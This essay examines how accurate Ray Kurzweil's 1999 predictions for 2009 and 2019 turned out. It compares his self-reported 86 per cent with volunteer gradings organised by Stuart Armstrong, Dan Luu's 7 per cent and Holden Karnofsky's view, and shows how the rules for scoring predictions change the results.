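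Big Think's *Why Ray Kurzweil's Predictions Are Right 86% of the Time*, published for the 2013 new year, treats the 86 per cent figure as an established fact that needs explaining. HowStuffWorks' *The Singularity by 2045, Plus 6 Other Ray Kurzweil Predictions* more carefully calls it a rate that Kurzweil claims. The software engineer Dan Luu, who graded several futurists' predictions and gave Kurzweil 7 per cent, quotes Peter Diamandis as one of those who repeat the higher figure. Diamandis was hardly a neutral judge, since he and Kurzweil had founded Singularity University, which charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course on exponential technologies.

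Kurzweil made a slightly stronger claim in 2017, when he told Fortune (2017) that anyone who searched for his record would find a 150-page paper on 147 predictions, "86% were correct, 78% were exactly to the year". The numbers are the same as in 2010, but he now called the essentially correct predictions simply correct and said the entirely correct ones were right to the year, a precision he had earlier disclaimed. He can't excuse the late predictions by saying he specified them only by decade and also claim that the others were right to the year. Many of those others had no particular year to hit, such as the prediction that cables would be "disappearing", which was already true in 2005 and still true in 2015.

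## What did independent graders find for 2009?

Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI forecasts at the University of Oxford, was dissatisfied with the ratings of Kurzweil's predictions he found online, so he made his own in 2012. He counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter, picked ten at random and graded each one as written, though he gave them until the end of 2011 to come true. He judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and couldn't classify the other.

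### Ten paragraphs at random

Armstrong gave his clearest passes to the predictions about computers in schools and reading machines for blind people. He gave weaker passes to those about disappearing cables and voice interfaces. He thought Apple's Siri matched Kurzweil's description of a voice interface almost perfectly, except that it had no animated face. Apple built Siri into the iPhone in October 2011, so this pass relied on the two extra years, as did at least one other. He failed the predictions about dictation, students' computers, intelligent roads and virtual experiences. The unclassifiable paragraph predicted an underclass of stable size, which Armstrong found could be shown to be growing or shrinking depending on the measure.

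He then asked what ten verdicts could say about the whole list. Suppose each prediction has the same unknown chance p of being true, and that before grading every value of p is equally likely. If the unclassifiable paragraph is as likely to be true as false, the probability of each value of p after grading is proportional to

p⁵(1 − p)⁵ + p⁶(1 − p)⁴

The average of this distribution is a little over 54 per cent. Kurzweil's figure of 86 per cent falls at the 99th percentile, so there is only about a 1 per cent chance that his true rate was that high. When Armstrong changed two of the doubtful verdicts in Kurzweil's favour, 86 per cent was still at the 94th percentile. A sample of ten is therefore enough to cast serious doubt on Kurzweil's figure, if one accepts Armstrong's verdicts.

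One reader graded the same ten paragraphs before looking at Armstrong's answers and put the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent. The two agreed on six paragraphs, including all four that Armstrong had marked as failures. They disagreed about cables, voice interfaces, reading machines and the underclass, mostly because the reader wanted every part of a paragraph to be basically right, while Armstrong would pass one that was mostly right. For example, the paragraph on cables lists five kinds of device that would go wireless, and another reader counted one clear hit (microphones), one clear miss (displays) and three that were mostly misses. Armstrong replied that he had thought he was being too harsh.

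The stricter reader added that Kurzweil would have scored higher if each sentence had been graded separately. Armstrong's next exercise used nearly that method.

### 172 statements and nine volunteers

Armstrong split the chapter into 172 short statements. In late 2012 he asked for graders in *Checking Kurzweil's track record*, a post on Less Wrong, the forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded. He also advertised on Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them submitted grades. Each grader received the statements in a different random order and worked through as many as they liked, marking each one true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

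Armstrong reprinted his instructions to graders in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013). He told them to read the predictions as someone in 1999 would have, including words like "many" and "routinely", and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. A prediction counted as correct only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have made use of it. Other rules were more lenient. An obvious prediction such as "computers will get faster" would count in full as true, and the deadline was again 2011. Graders also had to judge each statement independently of the others.

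The nine volunteers made 531 assessments. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a journal article that uses Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies, break them down like this:

| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
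| False | 172 | 32% |

In *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013), Armstrong sums this up as 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. (The first figure is nearer 43 per cent if one adds the assessments before rounding.)

Meanwhile, Malo Bourgon ran a second exercise on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for doing useful work. About five people graded 171 of the statements, with second opinions on 33 of them. They were much harsher, rating 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false.

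Both groups graded practically the same list of Kurzweil's predictions, so the gap of 12 or 13 points between them must come from the graders or the rules they followed. The Youtopia volunteers chose which statements to grade, and their instructions left out the rule about judging each statement on its own. This may have lowered their score, since a grader who has just marked a forecast of intelligent highways as wrong might be reluctant to credit the remark that local roads are still conventional.

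### Few graders, mostly from one forum

The 531 assessments average about three per statement, but two people supplied more than half of them. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, while another graded only ten. Luu reports that the second most active grader covered 68 per cent of the list and that nobody else reached half.

Luu also identifies Armstrong as the person who graded the entire list, and counts eight graders and 506 grades. Armstrong's own account is more reliable. In his post on the method, he reports nine volunteers and 531 assessments, and in his post on the results, he thanks Olivia Schaefer for grading the entire list. The published grades are anonymous, so Luu may have assumed that the one complete set was Armstrong's. The correction matters a little because the 42 per cent therefore excludes the opinion of Armstrong, who designed the exercise and had already published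 a verdict.

Armstrong checked whether the busiest graders had swung the result. He averaged the nine graders' scores, which cut Schaefer's weight from about a third to a ninth, and the totals moved by only about a percentage point. This doesn't answer Luu's main complaint, that the data are sparse and noisy. Luu also objects that graders picked their statements arbitrarily, which would make pooled totals hard to interpret. That seems unfair to the nine, who kept to their random lists apart from three slips. The objection fits the Youtopia group better, although its members graded nearly all the statements between them.

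Armstrong published the raw grades but did not report how often two people gave the same statement the same grade. Before the exercise began, one reader had advised him to do so, as psychologists routinely do when a measurement depends on judgement. Another reader looked through the grades and had the impression that the nine graders disagreed with each other more than the Youtopia volunteers did. However, the Youtopia second opinions may not have been independent, since they went into a column next to the first.

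The graders also knew whose predictions they were judging. Armstrong first argued that few technically minded people would be ignorant of Kurzweil's forecasts, but several readers replied that they had barely heard of him. Armstrong argued more convincingly that anyone who researched the statements online would soon find their source. Some volunteers had read Armstrong's earlier post. One who offered to grade ten statements warned Armstrong that he expected a low score because he had found *The Singularity Is Near* "utterly, comprehensively wrongheaded", though it isn't clear whether he was among the nine who finished. After the first sample, a reader had suggested a control in which some graders would see the reverse of a prediction, such as "technology X will not be ubiquitous", to test whether people tend to agree with whatever they are shown. Armstrong's 172 statements were all Kurzweil's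 own predictions, with none reversed.

Luu distrusts the graders altogether because he thinks Less Wrong readers often endorse claims that are plainly wrong. His example is a comment on why so few cars have six doors. Readers of *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* (2022), a reply on Less Wrong, tracked the comment down and found that it had five upvotes and might well be right. This is weak evidence against the forum. A more ordinary worry is that people who read the same site may share the same idea of what Kurzweil meant, so nine of them would provide less evidence than nine strangers. It's hard to say which way that would push the score, because Less Wrong attracted people who took machine intelligence seriously, but many of them were also impatient with Kurzweil.

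### Where the verdicts differed

A reader asked for the graders' comments to compare them with Kurzweil's own analysis. Only about a quarter of the grades had comments, and Armstrong thought the graders would be uncomfortable seeing them published. Even without the comments, some differences between the graders' assessments and Kurzweil's are clear.

Intelligent roads were the most visible failure on the list, but Kurzweil had also marked his self-driving forecast wrong. Armstrong's list includes one statement that intelligent roads are in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and another that local roads are still predominantly conventional. One grader reported marking the first false and the second true. The passage therefore got half marks, although the second statement would have been true even if roads had not changed since 1999.

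Splitting predictions can also count against Kurzweil. He graded one whole passage as a single prediction, but Armstrong's list separates out its claim that voice interfaces often come with animated personalities, so that claim can fail on its own. As one reader pointed out, when several sentences depend on the same technology and it doesn't arrive, Kurzweil may count one failure where Armstrong's graders count four.

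These differences in counting can't explain most of the gap. If Armstrong's list were Kurzweil's 147 predictions plus 25 more statements, all of them false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still give him 74 per cent. The real lists don't match so neatly, but a fall from 86 to 42 per cent requires a lot of disagreement about whether the predictions came true.

Much of that disagreement concerns adverbs and adjectives. One reader thought Kurzweil used "common" for anything one could buy and "typical" for anything that wouldn't cause surprise. The reader would call a thing common if seeing it caused no surprise, and typical only if its absence would. Kurzweil claimed that computers in clothing were "common". A few gadgets on sale are enough to make that true under the usage the reader attributed to Kurzweil, but not nearly enough under the reader's own. The same reader objected to counting a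 chip with several cores as several computers.

The forecast of "continued economic expansion", which The New Atlantis picked out as its favourite failure, can also be read loosely or strictly. The American economy was larger in 2009 than in 1999, so on a loose reading it had expanded. But it shrank sharply in 2009, during the worst recession since the 1930s, and a reader in 1999 would hardly have taken "continued" to allow for that. Armstrong's instructions push graders towards the stricter reading.

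### An acceptable forecaster with poor self-assessment?

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil "remains an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The second half of this is much better supported than the first.

Predictions that came true late don't explain the gap, because the graders' deadline of 2011 gave Kurzweil the same two extra years that he allowed himself for "essentially correct" predictions. Undecided cases don't explain it either, because counting all of them as successes would raise his score only to 54 per cent with the nine volunteers and 43 per cent with the Youtopia group.

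Kurzweil could still argue that the graders didn't know the facts, and this does happen. The strict reader who regraded the first ten paragraphs nearly failed one because they had never heard of the devices it described, and changed the verdict after following a link Armstrong had supplied. But for Kurzweil's 86 per cent to be right, about three-quarters of the grades below "weakly true" would have to be mistakes. Some of the gap also comes from different standards, because Armstrong told his graders not to give the predictions the benefit of the doubt, while Kurzweil gave it to himself freely. Armstrong's rule seems right for a published forecast, since readers in 1999 had only the words on the page.

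Armstrong wrote that even 30 per cent accuracy was much better than chance, but when a reader asked how he had calculated the chance rate, he said that it was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to establish one. He based the impression on how specific many of the predictions were, such as the one that people would harvest idle computers on the internet to make virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. In the later journal article, Armstrong and colleagues called the 42 per cent "impressive" and treated it as support for Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing. That goes too far, because the total includes predictions about conventional local roads and the rise of China, neither of which tells us much about the price of computing.

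People disagreed even about Kurzweil's prediction that China would emerge as a powerful economic player. One grader thought it was impressive. Another reader called it obvious, since China already had the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999 and was growing faster than the six larger ones. A third replied that fast-growing countries often stall, as Japan had, and that China's growth looked inevitable only in hindsight.

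The grader who had marked the two statements about roads thought the percentages were useful for checking the score Kurzweil gave himself. He thought that using them to decide whether to trust Kurzweil more than other forecasters would be a misuse of the data.

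## How did the 2019 predictions fare?

In 2020 a reader of Armstrong's old results pointed out that the 2019 chapter could now be graded too. Armstrong recruited new volunteers that April and published their grades in May. The new volunteers were much harsher than the nine people who had graded the 2009 chapter. About 24 per cent of the new grades were "true" or "weakly true", and about two-thirds were "false" or "weakly false".

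### 105 statements and 34 assessors

Armstrong divided the chapter into 105 statements and sent them to each volunteer in a random order, asking for at least ten grades. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), his post on the results, reports that 46 people signed up with a valid email address and 34 of them returned grades. Twenty-four graded all 105 statements and the other ten averaged about 56 each, for a total of 3,078 assessments.

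This largely fixed the main weakness of the 2013 exercise, its small number of grades. Each statement now had about 29 grades instead of three, and nobody supplied more than 3.4 per cent of the total. Four assessors left gaps instead of working through their lists in order. Luu objects to adding up the grades partly because of such gaps, but Armstrong found that excluding these four assessors left the results the same to two significant figures.

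Luu also distrusts grades from Less Wrong readers in general. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* answers that nearly half of the assessors let Armstrong name them, and many have written a lot online, so a sceptic can read their work and judge. The named assessors include Zvi Mowshowitz, Nuño Sempere and Daniel Kokotajlo, who all write about AI or forecasting. The sceptic still can't tell who gave which grade, because Armstrong removed the names from the data he published.

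The assessors used the same scale as in 2013, from 1 for true to 5 for false. In *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong instructed them to grade only accuracy and ignore how obvious a statement was, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would count as true. They also had to treat a date as part of the prediction. In his example, a forecast of a major pandemic in 2018 would be false or weakly false, while a forecast of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. Kurzweil might object to this rule, since he says he specified his predictions only by decade.

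Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but looked true by April 2020, after COVID-19 had closed schools and offices. Armstrong hesitated, then told assessors to judge the world of 2019 and ignore the pandemic, since nobody knew which changes would last. This seems right because, as one reader argued, Kurzweil had described remote teaching as normal, not as an emergency measure. Another reader pointed out that people could have held most of their meetings online for about ten years and hadn't wanted to. The choice of year hardly affects the totals. If every assessor had switched both statements from false to true, the share of favourable grades would have risen by only about two percentage points.

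### How the grades were distributed

| Verdict | 2009 statements, nine volunteers | 2019 statements, 34 assessors |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The 2019 figures come from a June 2020 Slashdot news item, *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, and add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. One reader of Armstrong's post gave the share of false predictions as 50 per cent, but Armstrong wrote that more than half of them were strongly wrong, which fits 52 per cent better.

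The share of "true" grades fell by 15 percentage points between the two exercises and the share of "false" grades rose by 20, while the three middle verdicts barely changed. The 2019 chapter's assessors were, if anything, more certain than the earlier chapter's, since 64 per cent of their grades were an outright "true" or "false", up from 59 per cent. The average grade went from 3.1, almost exactly "cannot decide", to 3.8, which is close to "weakly false".

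Before giving the results, Armstrong asked his readers to guess them. Another ten years might have let Kurzweil's trends overcome the noise, or might have given the predictions more ways to go wrong. One reader shifted the 2009 distribution towards "false", guessing 35 to 45 per cent for "false" and 20 to 25 per cent for "weakly false". This overestimated Kurzweil's accuracy and got the shape of the distribution wrong. The reader decided that a better model would have most predictions failing completely and the rest spread fairly evenly between true and weakly false, which matches the 2019 column.

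Twelve per cent of the assessors' grades were "true", which Slashdot misreported as 12 per cent of the predictions. The number of true predictions depends on how one combines the 29 or so grades that each statement received. Luu averaged them and found that only 3 of the 105 statements had a mean that rounds to "true", while 32 had a mean of 4.5 or worse. In the reply to Luu on Less Wrong, the poster found that six statements had a median grade of "true", meaning at least half of their assessors chose it, and that "true" was the most common grade for 14 statements. These counts stayed the same when the poster removed nine assessors with substantial gaps.

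### Where the assessors agreed

The assessors were unanimous about five statements, and they marked all five false:

- Phone calls routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images, which people see through displays worn at the eye.
- People can mistake an electronic projection of someone for the person's physical presence.
- An artificial tactile environment that envelops the whole body is widely available and fully convincing.
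- This technology is popular for medical examinations, and for sex with other people or with simulated partners.
- People often prefer it even when a human partner is nearby, because it is safer and improves the experience.

All five concern virtual presence or touch, and Armstrong saw them as another case of technologists expecting virtual reality too soon. The first two depend on convincing projected images and the other three on convincing artificial touch, so all five failed because two technologies were missing. This overlap doesn't explain the low score, because leaving out the five statements would only raise the share of favourable grades from 24 per cent to about 25.

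The unanimous verdicts also help address the worry that an assessor might have reversed the scale. While Armstrong was recruiting, a reader warned him that someone was bound to do this and enter a 5 for a prediction that was entirely true. Armstrong promised to check for the mistake by looking at the statements with near consensus. An assessor who had made it would have given these five predictions a 1, so either nobody who graded them did so or Armstrong caught it.

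The assessors did not unanimously rate any prediction true. The best-rated one, with a mean of 1.3, was that the human underclass would still exist and still be an issue. (Thirty assessors would give that mean if 21 chose "true" and nine chose "weakly true".) Armstrong defended the prediction as less trivial than it looks, because many people in 1999 foresaw utopian changes. Slashdot commenters were less impressed, and one pointed out that class struggle is an issue in every human society. The prediction is safer than Kurzweil's 2009 one that the underclass would stay the same size, because he could be right whether it grew or shrank.

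The runner-up, with a mean of 1.4, was about privacy. Kurzweil predicted that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would remain a major political and social issue because databases would record almost everything a person did. Armstrong gave him credit for this forecast. It seems the better of the two, since someone who foresaw strong encryption in 1999 could easily have concluded that privacy would stop being a problem.

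### Where they disagreed

To measure disagreement, Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of each statement's grades, which is roughly how far a typical grade lies from their average. It is 0 if everyone agrees, about 1.4 if equal numbers choose each of the five verdicts, and 2 if half choose "true" and half "false". The average for the 105 statements was 0.97, or about one step on the scale, such as from "false" to "weakly false". For example, a statement graded by 30 assessors would have this standard deviation if 14 chose "false", ten "weakly false", three "cannot decide" and three "weakly true".

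Armstrong called this a medium tendency to agree. For comparison, the standard deviation of all 3,078 grades taken together is about 1.5. The figure for each statement would also have been about 1.5 if the assessors had handed out the same mixture of grades without looking at the statements. They clearly agreed more closely than that, but at least two-fifths of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) came from people disagreeing about the same statement.

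The assessors disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about the prediction that computing would be everywhere, so that a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. An even spread of grades would have a smaller standard deviation, so the grades must have clustered towards the two ends of the scale. Armstrong thought the assessors might have differed over the meaning of "everywhere" and "rarely an issue", or over which students they had in mind. The timing may also have contributed, because they were grading while schools were closed and lessons had moved online. A child without a computer then had an obvious problem, which is hard to ignore even when one has been told to.

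The next largest disagreement (standard deviation 1.6) was over a prediction that electronic devices would have fully replaced rotating memories, such as hard disks. This disagreement is harder to blame on vague wording. Armstrong allowed that "fully" might have caused trouble but considered the prediction simply false. He seems to be right, since hard disks were still on sale in 2019. The assessors who marked it true may have done so because their own laptops no longer had hard disks.

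The assessors also disagreed about the prediction that cochlear implants, which give some deaf people a sense of hearing, would be very effective and widely used. "True" was the most common grade, but the mean was about 2.5 because many people chose "weakly false" or "false". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* suggests that the assessors either had different ideas of "very effective" and "widely used" or had similar ideas but didn't look up the numbers. The second possibility matters more for the exercise as a whole, because adding assessors doesn't help much if few of them check the facts.

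*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* reports that more than 46 per cent of assessors chose "cannot decide" for the statement that it was "now fully recognized" that the brain has many specialized regions, each with its own pattern of connections. This was the highest share for any statement. One reader thought the statement was blindingly obvious, since anatomists had distinguished parts of the brain since antiquity, and suspected that Kurzweil had included it only to lead into his next sentences. Armstrong replied that he had included everything phrased as a prediction, without judging whether it was trivial. By his own rules, an obviously true statement should have counted as true. Many of the assessors probably used "cannot decide" to mean that this wasn't really a prediction, in which case some of the 10 per cent in the middle of the table doesn't reflect uncertainty about the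 facts.

Other statements were hard to understand once Armstrong had taken them out of context. One was that it is not always clear who is "productively" engaged and who is not. A volunteer asked what this meant, and whether it was about distinguishing employees who were working from those who were shirking.

One reader looked for a pattern in all these judgements using principal component analysis, which tries to explain many numbers with a few underlying factors. The four largest factors explained only 14, 11, 9 and 8 per cent of the variation, so no single factor accounted for most of it. A plot of the predictions showed no clear groups either, although the reader thought some of the smaller factors might correspond to batches of related statements, such as those about virtual reality. The reader also said they might have used the software wrongly, so this is weak evidence that no pattern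 exists.

### Were they worse than the 2009 predictions?

Armstrong concluded that the 2019 predictions had done "considerably worse" than those for 2009. The share of favourable grades was about 18 percentage points below the 42 per cent in *Assessing Kurzweil*, but only 6 points below the Youtopia volunteers' 30 per cent, so a change of graders could account for much of the difference. None of the people Armstrong thanked by name in 2020 were among those he had named in 2013, so there's no obvious way to correct for this by comparing one person's grades for both lists.

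The rules had also changed. Kurzweil's predictions had two extra years to come true in the 2013 assessment but none in the 2020 one, which made the later assessment stricter. But Armstrong also dropped two of the stricter rules in *Assessing Kurzweil*, those about the benefit of the doubt and about whether a prediction would have been useful in 1999, and asked the new assessors to interpret ambiguous words intuitively. These changes probably made the 2020 assessment more lenient, so it's hard to say whether the new rules raised or lowered the score overall.

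The 2019 predictions were also harder to get right, since many of them build on those for 2009. The lower score could mean that it's harder to predict twenty years ahead than ten, or that Kurzweil was bolder about 2019, and the grades can't distinguish between these explanations.

The 2019 predictions probably did worse than the 2009 ones. Their score of 24 per cent is below both scores the 2009 list received in 2013, and 67 per cent of their grades were unfavourable, a higher share than either group gave the 2009 list. However, the true difference could be much smaller than 18 points.

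Armstrong strongly suspected that most people's 1999 predictions for 2019 would have been much worse than Kurzweil's. The exercise assessed only Kurzweil's predictions, so it provides no evidence either way. One reader new to the book found his predictions "surprisingly bad" for only twenty years ahead.

Kurzweil doesn't seem to have published a self-assessment for 2019 comparable to his 2010 essay. His figure of 86 per cent covers only the 2009 predictions. If he had graded the 2019 predictions the same way, he would almost certainly have given himself more than 24 per cent, but he would have had to disagree with these assessors about many plain facts to get near 86. Even if we count every grade except "false" as a success, including "weakly false", he scores about 48 per cent.

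## How should predictions like these be scored?

Counting more of the same grades as successes raised the score from 24 per cent to 48. The people who graded Kurzweil's predictions disagreed about the facts, but they also followed different rules. Those rules explain much of the differences among his own 86 per cent for 2009, the volunteers' 42 per cent and Luu's 7 per cent.

### Luu's 7 per cent

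Luu graded a different list. Diamandis had supported the 86 per cent figure with a link to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu used an archived copy from that time. He counted 4 successes among 59 predictions he could rate, or 7 per cent. Counting three more arguable ones as successes gives 7 of 62, or 11 per cent.

These aren't the 147 predictions behind the 86 per cent figure. The list covers several books and deadlines, starting with a voice-activated typewriter due in 1985. About three-fifths of its items are for 2019, a year the volunteers also graded harshly. They would probably have scored a list with this mix of dates at about 30 per cent, so the difference to explain is between 30 and 7 per cent.

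Some of that gap comes from how Wikipedia's editors condensed the book. The volunteers' two best-rated statements for 2019 were that the underclass would still exist and that privacy would still be a major issue. Neither is a separate item on the Wikipedia list. The item about the underclass is that its basic needs are met, which Luu marked false. The item about privacy begins with the permanent recording of everything people do in public places and at work. Luu marked the whole item false because this was true only of some public spaces in some countries. Luu and the volunteers may have agreed on all the facts in both cases.

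Luu left seven items ungraded. He called four of them undefined, including three about raw computing speed, which he considers a nearly meaningless measure. He didn't look up the other three because the score was already too low for them to matter. Even if all seven had been successes, the score would have risen only to about 17 per cent.

Rennie complained that Kurzweil switched between literal and loose readings when it suited him. Luu switches too, but mostly to Kurzweil's disadvantage, since a prediction usually has to be right both literally and in spirit for Luu to pass it. He fails the prediction that virtual artists will emerge in all the arts as "not even close in spirit", though he concedes it may be technically true. He fails another on the literal meaning of "and". But he passes the prediction that people can talk to their computers, which was technically possible in 2009, although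 he thinks it failed in spirit.

### One forecast under several rules

Kurzweil's passage about intelligent roads in the 2009 chapter is a useful test because half of it came true. He predicted that such roads would be in use, "primarily for long-distance travel", and that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". In 2009 local roads were still conventional, but ordinary drivers had no highways that steered their cars for them.

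A grader first has to decide how many predictions the passage contains. If it's one, and every part must be true, Kurzweil gets 0 out of 1. Armstrong's list has two statements, which gives Kurzweil 1 out of 2. Wikipedia's list combines the highways with driverless cars and leaves out the local roads, so his score is again 0 out of 1. A grader could also count three claims in the passage (the roads exist, people use them mainly for long journeys, and local roads are conventional), for a score of 1 out of 3.

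Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* argued about how to grade this passage. One thought that "though" joins two independent claims, so two grades were fair. Another replied that saying intelligent roads are mainly for long journeys already implies that local roads are conventional, so the second sentence adds almost nothing. A third wanted to treat the passage as one ambitious prediction worth two points. The second reader seems right about what Kurzweil was telling people in 1999, so the claim about local roads hardly deserves its own grade.

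There's no natural way to divide a text into separate predictions. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research collected predictions by three science-fiction writers, and its staff found 14 in one newspaper article by Isaac Asimov. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, later gave the article to OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024. It extracted between 12 and 17 predictions, depending on the run, while an older model extracted between 6 and 17. In a typical run, o1's list lacked four of Arb's predictions, and Spicer thought it had probably merged two of them into other predictions about space.

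Scorers next have to decide how broadly to read the word "are" in a prediction. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that "X is Y" might mean that X is always, usually, commonly or sometimes Y, or that X is Y at least once. On the weakest reading, intelligent roads are in use if one exists anywhere. The test on Interstate 15 would satisfy this, and Kurzweil would get 2 out of 2. But engineers ran that test in 1997, so the prediction would have been true before the book came out. A forecaster can't have meant something that weak. Luu makes the same argument about displays built into glasses. Pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so a few specialized users in 2009 don't make the prediction a success.

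Even when a prediction uses a word like "half" or "most", the grader has to decide what to count. Kurzweil predicted that at least half of all transactions would take place online. In his 2010 essay he marks this correct, relying heavily on foreign exchange, where banks trade trillions of dollars a day electronically. He may well be right if transactions are measured by value, but he could easily be wrong if they are measured by number, since buying a cup of coffee would then count as much as a billion-dollar currency swap.

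Allowing extra time doesn't help the prediction about intelligent roads, which were no more in use in 2011 than in 2009, but it does help some of Kurzweil's others. He predicted that most purchases of books, music and films would involve no physical object. He concedes that this wasn't quite true in 2009 but says it was largely true in 2010. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* suggests that the length of the forecast should matter. A forecaster who predicted in 1960 that something would happen in 2010 is technically wrong if it happens in 2011, but this is very different from having predicted it for 1965 and still waiting. By that standard, a two-year delay is a bigger error in the 2009 chapter, where it's a fifth of the forecast's length, than in the 2019 chapter, where it's a tenth.

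Allowing extra time can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020. Britain left at the end of that month, so Caplan won, but he would have lost if the bet had allowed an extra month. Kurzweil made many forecasts that something would not yet have happened, including the one about local roads. A grader who gives his inventions two more years should also check whether these forecasts still held two years later.

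The grader then has to decide how to score a prediction that is partly true. Half credit gives the road passage 50 per cent, the same as splitting it into two predictions. Kurzweil and Luu disagreed about another compound prediction, from the 1999 book, that computers would range in size from rings and pins to credit cards to thin books. Kurzweil marked it essentially correct because there were book-sized computers and music players not much larger than a credit card. Luu marked it false because only the book-sized computers existed and the prediction required every size.

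If several people grade the passage, its score depends on how their votes are combined. Suppose ten people grade it as a single statement. Six choose "false", three choose "weakly false" because of the local roads, and one chooses "weakly true". The passage gets 10 per cent if the score is the share of favourable votes. But the average grade is "weakly false", so the passage counts as a failure if each statement gets a single verdict.

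| Rule for the road passage | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One statement, every part must be true | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Wikipedia's version, without the local roads | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Three statements | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Two statements | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Two statements, two extra years | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Two statements, a single test road counts as "in use" | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| One statement, half credit for a half-truth | ½ of 1 | 50% |
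| One statement, ten hypothetical votes added up | 1 of 10 votes | 10% |
| One statement, the same ten votes averaged | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The road passage is an extreme case because it has only two parts. But what counts as a success also greatly affects the volunteers' full results. The sliding scale in this table gives a full point for "true", three-quarters for "weakly true", and so on down to nothing for "false".

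| What counts as a success | 2009 statements, nine volunteers | 2019 statements, 34 assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Only "true" | 27% | 12% |
| "True" and "weakly true" | 42% | 24% |
| The same, leaving out "cannot decide" | 48% | 26% |
| Sliding scale | 48% | 29% |
| Everything except "false" | 68% | 48% |

None of these rules raises the 2009 score to 86 per cent or lowers the 2019 score to 7 per cent. The choice of rule affects the score from Kurzweil's own verdicts much less, because he put so few predictions in the middle categories. He would get 78 per cent if only "entirely correct" counted, and 92 per cent with half credit for the partially correct ones.

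### Luu and Karnofsky on the volunteers' votes

Luu's main criticism of the 2019 exercise is that people read the share of votes as a share of predictions. Twelve per cent of the votes were "true". This could mean that every assessor rated the same 12 or 13 of the 105 statements "true" and rejected the rest, or that each statement got "true" from only about one assessor in eight.

Luu prefers to use the average score for each statement. Only 3 of the 105 averages round to "true", which he treats as an accuracy of perhaps 3 per cent, close to his own figure for the Wikipedia list. But only 32 statements average 4.5 or worse, which rounds to "false". The other 70 fall in between, and it's odd to treat them all as failures.

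An average also lets a few dissenters have a large effect on the result, an objection that *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* raises. If 29 people vote on a statement, four votes of "false" keep the average from rounding to "true", even if the other 25 people all thought the statement was plainly true. The median and the most common vote, which give 6 and 14 true statements, avoid this problem. All three methods measure how many predictions came true better than the vote total does, but their results range from 3 to 13 per cent.

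Holden Karnofsky took a more favourable view of the same data in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and sceptics had asked whether anyone had ever been good at predicting the distant future. He noted that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 received about as many favourable grades as unfavourable ones, while those for 2019 received almost three times as many unfavourable grades as favourable ones. He judged Kurzweil's record to be between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable hits.

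Luu replied that Karnofsky had rounded up twice, first by relying on the vote totals and then by counting "weakly true" as true. Luu argues that, on a strict reading, anything short of "true" is false. He also thinks Karnofsky's errors consistently favour the conclusion that we should trust long-range forecasts.

The first charge is only half right. Karnofsky does confuse votes with predictions when he writes that 52 per cent of the 2019 predictions were flatly false, but this mistake made Kurzweil look worse, since by Luu's own averages only 30 per cent were. The second charge depends on what the assessors meant. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* rejects treating every grade below "true" as "false", partly because a grade is only an opinion and is weak evidence of whether the prediction came true.

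The poster would rather judge the predictions directly than defer to any combination of votes. Of the 14 statements for which "true" was the most common vote, the poster considered eight true and perhaps five or six non-trivial. Eight out of 105 is just under 8 per cent, which is close to Luu's figure. This is a minimum, because it excludes any true statements among the other 91.

### What would a good score be?

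Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark for "fine" and says one has to look at the predictions and judge how hard they were. Getting half right would be a poor score for coin tosses but an amazing one for picking the winners of horse races. Nobody knows what score an ordinary person would have got on Kurzweil's predictions.

One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought random predictions would be the wrong comparison, because anyone who knows that the Earth will stay in orbit can beat them. This reader thought it would be more useful to know whether Kurzweil did better than they would have done themselves. Another reader suggested asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's predictions they believe, then comparing their answers with what has happened ten years later. A third had more or less done this already, having read the 1999 book in high school and marked which predictions seemed right,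 and offered to look for the old copy.

Those notes would be valuable but would make the comparison too easy for the non-expert, because it's harder to think of a prediction than to agree or disagree with one. Lots of people were talking about nanotechnology in the 1990s, so a reader only had to decide whether it would be widespread by the date given. Far fewer would have thought of putting high-resolution computers in jewellery and connecting them in a network around the body. That prediction was wrong, but it took more imagination than many of the correct ones.

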